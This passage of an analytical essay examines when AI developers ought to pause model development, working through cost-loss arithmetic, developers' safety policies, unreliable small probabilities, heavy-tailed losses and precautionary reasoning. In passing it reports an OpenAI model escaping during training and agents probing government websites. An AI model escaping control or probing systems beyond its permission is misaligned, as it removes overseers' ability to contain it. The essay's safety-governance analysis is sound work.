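Suppose a developer is about to publish a model's parameters, which it cannot recall once people have downloaded them. Publication would bring 3 units of benefit. There is a one in 5,000 chance of a serious flaw, which would cause 10,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 2 units and the expected net benefit is 1. Under the simple rule, the developer should publish.

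But suppose another month of testing would reduce the benefit by 0.5 and have a 90% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. Waiting would leave an expected harm of 0.2 and a net gain of about 2.3 (ignoring false alarms). The developer should wait, even though publishing immediately is better than never publishing. If the testing couldn't find the flaw, waiting would reduce the net gain to 0.5, so waiting is worthwhile only if the developer learns or fixes something in the meantime.

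The same reasoning favours an early pause over a late one, because a company can end a pause the next day but can't undo a disaster. A pause may also have permanent drawbacks, such as a lost lead over competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He favours slowing down instead, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

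On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Tying the end of the delay to progress makes the company more likely to use the time. However, the people who stand to lose from a longer delay will also judge whether the progress is satisfactory.

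Anthropic is also trying out a fixed 14-day wait after training each model that advances the state of the art, before using the model to help improve future ones. The wait doesn't depend on an alarm, so it could help against dangers that give little warning. But it will help only if testers can find in two weeks what they missed during training.

### Deciding in advance

OceanGate's chief executive had a commercial reason to keep *Titan* diving and the power to explain away its warning signs. AI companies can reduce this problem by deciding how to respond before a warning arrives. Nobody knows yet which product a pause would delay, so it is easier to weigh the downsides fairly. Deciding early also saves time when a response has to begin within minutes, and it lets outsiders check the company's conduct against its plan.

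A company's interests may also differ from everyone else's. Suppose it pays the full cost of a pause but would bear only 1% of the loss from a disaster. It would then pause only when the probability of disaster reached 1 in 100, instead of 1 in 10,000. It would ignore an alarm that indicated a probability of 9 in 10,000, although pausing would save society about nine times what it cost. More accurate monitoring wouldn't change this, but a binding commitment or a law could.

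Zhang and colleagues describe frontier safety policies as commitments developers make in advance about what they will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish and follow such policies, though the developers still write the policies themselves. The European Union's voluntary code of practice asks companies to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and to estimate when their models will pass it, which should leave time to prepare.

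OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds at two levels, High and Critical. The company won't release a model with High capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model has Critical capabilities, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal group recommends which safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

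Under the cost-loss rule, a company should act well before it is sure when the possible loss is large. OpenAI did this with Astra, the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company reached this conclusion on 1 September, but it had already slowed Astra's development on 7 August because it could not "rule out" critical capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Waiting for proof would have left Astra without the extra safeguards for another 25 days.

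The August slowdown was also a response to the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework. The attack had shown what models might do during training and testing, regardless of their measured capabilities. A list of thresholds can cover only the dangers its writers have thought of, so a company also needs a rule for unforeseen ones, such as pausing any activity it can't explain.

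OpenAI paused again in September, after the model's escape. It suspended training, testing and the use of tools for its most capable models until it had checked its repairs and completed more adversarial tests. It also abandoned the escaped model's training run and planned to start a new one. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes the company as saying that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company is confident. They could more easily verify a restart condition stated in advance, such as a set number of consecutive failed escape attempts.

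A few days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Work would stop by default unless the developer had justified continuing, rather than go on until someone raised an alarm. OpenAI says it can't yet make these safety arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

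### Triggers that age or give way

Critics of fixed triggers point out that AI changes quickly, so a threshold may soon become too strict, for example because better safeguards have made a capability less dangerous. It could also become too lax. If the possible loss grows from 10,000 to 100,000 while the cost of pausing stays the same, a company that still waits for a probability of one in 10,000 will be using a threshold ten times too high. OpenAI calls its framework a "living document" and expects to keep revising it.

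A company that can revise its triggers for good reasons can also revise them because they have become inconvenient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. In February 2026, the company removed its commitment to pause. According to Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

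The cost-loss rule partly supports Anthropic's reasoning. If rivals would create 70% of the same danger anyway, one company's pause prevents at most 30% of the loss, so its threshold for pausing rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 3,000. Stronger competition also makes a pause more expensive. But the argument is a better case for a shared rule than for no rule, because every company can make it about the others, and then none pauses even when all would prefer a general pause.

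Mowshowitz is less sympathetic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he credits the policy with stronger safeguards and with leading other companies to write their own policies, but says some requirements changed when they became inconvenient. He thinks Anthropic has largely replaced firm barriers with a promise to make arguments it considers reasonable. The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), relies on published risk reports and includes a process for external review. It took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic lists it as the fourth revision in less than five months. Outsiders will struggle to hold a company to rules that change this often, even if most of the changes are improvements.

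Anthropic still uses thresholds, and it has declared one met earlier than it had to. That threshold is for AI research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. In a filing of 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic attributed the decision to "what we expect from future models", not to what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain. Relying on a forecast gives more lead time than waiting for a measurement, but it leaves more room for discretion, since a company could just as easily forecast that nothing will happen.

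Advance commitments are easiest to justify for short, reversible stops. A rule that pauses a run after 30 minutes of doubt does little harm when it is wrong, and it doesn't depend on a forecast of what AI will be able to do in two years. A trigger for a pause of several months is more likely to need revision. A company could allow revisions and still resist pressure to loosen its triggers by letting stricter ones take effect immediately, while requiring outside approval for looser ones and applying them only to models whose training had not yet begun.

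## What if the probabilities themselves cannot be trusted?

Under the cost-loss rule, a developer should act once the probability of disaster passes a threshold, but the calculation of that probability may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that an estimated disaster risk of one in a billion applies only if the argument behind it is sound. The chance of a serious mistake in the argument is usually far higher than one in a billion.

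### Errors in the argument

Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at 10^-9, its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under 10^-9 to the overall probability, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10^-6. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the total would still be about one in a million if the report had concluded that the disaster was impossible.

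A flaw rate of one in 1,000 may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals faced the same scrutiny as the leading ones. The chance of disaster if the argument fails is much harder to estimate, and they admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. The one-in-a-million estimate is therefore unreliable too, but it shows how little we can conclude from the original figure.

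Their test case is the safety of particle colliders. Before one American collider opened, physicists calculated that its chance of producing a form of matter that could destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 for the later Large Hadron Collider, though nobody can be that sure an argument is correct.

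Rare-event methods for AI produce similarly tiny figures, such as Angell and colleagues' 5 × 10^-12 for one request to Phi-4, which implies 0.005 expected failures in a billion answers. If there is a 1% chance that importance sampling missed a type of failure that occurs once in a million answers, the expected number rises to 10. That average combines a 99% chance of practically no failures with a 1% chance of about 1,000, because a flaw in the estimate affects every answer at once. A developer who carefully checked the first three million answers after release would probably discover the mistake, but would have no such chance to correct the estimate for a disaster that happens only once.

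A flawed argument for a very small probability is more likely to understate the risk than overstate it, because almost any other value is higher than an estimate close to zero. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their own argument may be flawed too. They reply that even with a 90% chance that readers should take the report's 10^-9 at face value, the remaining 10% chance of 10^-6 gives an average of about 10^-7. They accept that some very small probabilities are reliable, such as the odds of winning a lottery, because people understand the mechanism well.

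A second argument helps if it would fail for different reasons. If two arguments each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the overall risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. But if two estimates of an AI model's failure rate depend on the same automatic grader, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that the grader can't detect the failure at all, the risk is about one in ten million, however different the two methods are otherwise. Ord and colleagues also recommend checking a method's predictions for smaller, more common events, and having other people repeat the calculation.

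### Heavy-tailed losses

The size of the possible loss can be as hard to estimate as its probability. Analysts often start with the average of past losses, which works poorly if losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that the rarest ones are large enough to account for much of the average. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference by comparing human weight with wealth. Nobody weighs more than ten average adults, but one person can be richer than the poorest two billion combined.

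Suppose nine in 10 incidents cause a loss of 1 unit, nine in 100 cause a larger loss, nine in 1,000 cause an even larger one, and so on. The table gives the average loss in a record that contains the expected number of each kind of incident, down to the kind that occurs about once.

| Each tenfold rarer loss is | After 1,000 incidents | After 1 million | After 1 billion | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
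| 2 times larger | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 9 times larger | 3.1 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 9 |
| 10 times larger | 3.6 | 6.3 | 9.0 | infinite |

In the middle row, the average is still about a third too low after a billion incidents. In about one record in ten, an unusually rare loss within the first 1,000 incidents would at least triple the average. The bottom two rows look much alike after 1,000 incidents, although one has a finite average and the other doesn't.

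Taleb and colleagues give the 2008 financial crash as an example. Economic data had been so stable since the 1980s that people called the period "the great moderation", while banks were becoming more dependent on one another and so more likely to fail together. Copies of one AI model can also fail together, because they have the same flaws. A long record of small, separate incidents would be little help in estimating how much harm the copies could do by failing at once.

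### The dismal theorem

The economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that a heavy tail can also come from not knowing how widely outcomes vary. His "dismal theorem" concerns how much consumption people should give up now to guarantee a little more in a future that may be disastrous. Let c be future consumption as a share of today's, and let y = ln c. The theorem makes four assumptions:

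- y varies around a known average, with an unknown spread s;
- the assessor's prior for s is proportional to s^-k, which leaves some probability for very large spreads;
- the assessor has only a finite number of observations, n;
- an extra unit of consumption becomes rapidly more valuable as c approaches zero.

In the standard case, the value of an extra unit of consumption is proportional to c^-η, where c is current consumption and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, the unit is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved.

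If the assessor knew s, y might follow a normal distribution, whose tails are thin. Averaging over all possible values of s makes the tail heavier, so that the probability density of a very large fall in y shrinks only like |y|^-(n+k). Meanwhile, the value of an extra unit grows like e^(η|y|). The expected value of a guaranteed unit depends on their product:

e^(η|y|) / |y|^(n+k)

An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected value is infinite, however many observations the assessor has.

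How much this matters in practice depends on how soon the product starts to grow, which happens when |y| reaches (n + k)/η. With η = 2 and n + k = 20, consumption would by then have fallen to 1/22,000 of today's level, which nobody could survive. With n + k = 4, it would have fallen to 14%, which is a conceivable catastrophe. The theorem is therefore most relevant to new risks, about which people have little evidence.

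Weitzman removes the infinity by assuming a floor on consumption, below which people die. He derives the floor from how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. If η is 2 and a life is worth 100 times a person's consumption, the floor is 1% of today's level. If the right value is 1,000 times, because civilisation is at stake, the floor is 0.1%. The answer is then finite, but it can depend heavily on a floor that nobody knows how to set. In a later article, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

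Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviews the main replies. Some economists point out that the theorem gives the value of only the first tiny sacrifice. If that sacrifice is infinitely worthwhile, people should make more than a tiny one, but the best total may still be moderate. Millner answers that this assumes the benefit is certain to reach the future, which no climate policy can guarantee. Other critics reject the heavy tail because a different standard prior gives a thin one, and because physics may limit how much the planet can warm by a given date. Millner accepts both points but thinks consumption could still collapse at a finite temperature.

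He finds criticism of the theorem's assumptions about value more convincing. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, notes that under these assumptions society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 10^-1,000,000. We can avoid this conclusion by assuming a limit on how bad a catastrophe can be, but someone then has to choose the limit.

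Nordhaus also shows that a heavy tail is not enough to make the expected loss infinite. If the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to c^m, the expected loss is finite when m + 2 − η is above zero. It is finite for m = 1.5 and η = 2.5, but infinite for m = 1 and η = 3.5. (Nordhaus adds that the expected value of an extra unit, which Weitzman's theorem concerns, is also finite in the first case. By his own condition for that quantity, m + 1 − η > 0, it is infinite.)

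As a practical test, he suggests adding rarer and rarer events and seeing whether the best decision stops changing. Suppose planners who consider only earthquakes expected once a century would ban building within 100 metres of a fault. If including thousand-year and ten-thousand-year earthquakes barely changes the distance, they can ignore even rarer ones. If the distance keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the decision depends on events they know almost nothing about. An AI developer could similarly test a threshold for pausing by recalculating it with larger and larger possible losses.

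### The anthropic shadow

The historical record of disasters may also be misleading because some disasters would have left nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people therefore underestimate the risk of events that could cause human extinction.

In their example, an enormous volcanic eruption has a probability P of 1/2 in each million years, and humanity has a probability Q of 1/10 of surviving it. Given that humanity did survive the period, the probability that an eruption occurred is

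PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11

Survivors would therefore see eruptions in only one period out of 11, although the true rate is 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive an eruption, the record would never contain one, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people could then learn nothing about the risk from the record.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the calculation but disputes the conclusion. Survivors don't know the true rate and have to infer it from the record, and their survival is itself evidence that the rate is low. Suppose they find one eruption in 11 periods and consider only two possible values of P:

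| | If P = 1/2 | If P = 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The second row alone supports the higher rate by about four to one, the effect that worries Ćirković and colleagues. But survival was about 280 times more probable at the lower rate. The combined evidence supports the lower rate, which matches the record, by about 72 to one.

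The dispute is over whether people may count their own survival as evidence when they could not have observed anything else. Thomas imagines a Martian, Jill, who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She can clearly treat the Earth's long survival as evidence of a low rate of volcanic eruptions. Someone on Earth with the same information should reach the same conclusion, because being on Earth rather than Mars gives them no further information about volcanoes. Thomas acknowledges that the argument relies on a disputed view of how people should reason when the number of observers depends on chance. Still, it is hard to see why Jill and her counterpart on Earth should disagree about the rate.

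This disagreement affects the collider example. Physicists had reasoned that the collider was safe because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying the Earth. In 2005, after the American collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected that nobody would be here to notice if such a collision had destroyed it. Ord and colleagues treat this as a proven flaw in the safety argument, but if Thomas is right, the Earth's survival was good evidence of safety.

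On either view, the short history of capable AI agents is not very reassuring. Even if AI had not changed in that time, three years without a disaster would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly probability as high as 63%. Ordinary survivorship bias also remains a problem. For example, a researcher who studies only the AI systems still in use will miss those withdrawn after an accident.

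### Deciding without agreed probabilities

Deep uncertainty means that people cannot justify or agree on any probability distribution. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing under it, and these can recommend different actions in the same case. Suppose a monitor reports strange behaviour by a company's agents. It may be a false alarm, a local fault that limiting the agents' access would mostly contain, or a breach that has already done much of its damage. The table gives the total loss in each case, including the disruption from the company's response.

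| Action | False alarm | Local fault | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Restrict access | 5 | 20 | 90 |
| Pause everything | 40 | 40 | 80 |

**Expected loss with a range of priors.** Let x be the probability of a local fault, and suppose a breach is equally likely. The expected loss is 160x from carrying on and 5 + 100x from restricting access, so carrying on is better if x is below 8.3%. If the company's best guess is 2% but it can't rule out 10%, carrying on is better at the low end of its range and restricting access is better at the high end. One cautious rule is to assume the least favourable probability in the range, which here means restricting access.

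**Worst case.** The largest possible losses are 100, 90 and 80, so the company should pause. This rule ignores probabilities, so anyone who can imagine a bad enough outcome can determine the decision.

**Minimax regret** selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the actual loss and the smallest loss possible in that situation. Pausing for a false alarm has a regret of 40, as does carrying on through a local fault. Restricting access never has a regret above 10, so it is the rule's choice. Every option is bad in a breach, so regret there depends more on how much the options differ than on the size of the disaster.

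Under **robust satisficing**, the company sets the highest expected loss it will accept and picks the action that stays within that limit for the widest range of probabilities. With a limit of 20, carrying on is acceptable up to an x of 12.5% and restricting access up to 15%, so the company should restrict access. With a limit of 10, the thresholds fall to 6.25% and 5%, so it should carry on. The stricter limit leads to the less cautious action because restricting access causes a loss of 5, half the limit, even when nothing is wrong.

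The choice of rule also affects what the company should monitor. To minimise expected loss, it should look hardest for local faults. If a breach has been ruled out, restricting access is worthwhile once a local fault is 11% likely. Restricting access does little to stop a breach, so if a local fault has been ruled out, it is worthwhile only once a breach is 33% likely. Under the worst-case rule, the most useful evidence would show that a breach is impossible, since the company could then restrict access instead of pausing. Under minimax regret, the company would restrict access unless it became certain that there was a breach or that nothing was wrong.

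The timing of alarms would also depend on the decision rule. A company that relies on its best guess would raise one when x reached 8.3%. If it instead assumed the least favourable value, and that was five times its best guess, it would raise one when its best guess reached 1.7%. Under robust satisficing with a limit of 10, the company has to act before x reaches 5%, because above that even restricting access breaks the limit. Under the worst-case rule it should already have paused, so a stronger warning would not change its decision.

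Each of these rules still requires someone to judge which situations belong in the table, how wide the range of probabilities is, or how large a loss is acceptable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough probabilities from experts because people have nothing better to work with when they must choose, and doing nothing is itself a choice. This is a good reason to begin with expected loss and then check whether the decision stays the same across a reasonable range of probabilities. If it doesn't, the company can at least use the other rules to see what it would be risking.

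### Precaution and its own risks

Taleb and colleagues reject ordinary cost-benefit analysis for the small class of decisions that could lead to widespread and irreversible ruin. For these, they want anyone proposing an action to show with near-certainty that it is safe. They consider small amounts of nuclear power suitable for ordinary risk management, because an accident would do only local harm. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which they believe could spread and damage ecosystems everywhere.

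Their main argument is that small risks add up. A one in 10,000 chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but ruin becomes almost certain if people take that chance often enough. The total chance can stay small if the risk shrinks fast enough. If it halved each time, for example, the total would stay below one in 5,000. They add that people who distrust scientific models should be more cautious, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more probable.

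Taleb and colleagues also treat ruin as an infinite loss, so that no benefit can outweigh any real chance of it. But if acting and not acting both carry some chance of ruin, both have an infinite expected loss, and comparing expected losses can't help choose between them. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, but this is hard to establish for anything new, because the argument for it could be mistaken. Ord and colleagues consider someone who worries that dropping a pencil could destroy the world. With no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems equally likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

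In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects more broadly that precautions create risks of their own, so a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. He argues that people think the principle gives clear advice because they notice some of the risks and overlook others. For example, suppose that releasing an AI model adds a one in 10,000 chance of ruin but would help scientists prevent a pandemic that has a three in 10,000 chance of causing ruin. Releasing the model would reduce the total risk, even though withholding it looks more cautious.

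Sunstein's objection is strongest when the danger a precaution creates is as severe and well supported as the one it would prevent, and weaker when the precaution only delays a benefit. If a two-week pause costs a company some revenue but lets it check for a fault that could cause ruin, the two risks are not comparable. OpenAI's proposal to stop training by default unless the developer has justified continuing puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Taleb and colleagues want. Before stopping its models, the company would still have to consider what else they were doing, such as defending other computer systems.
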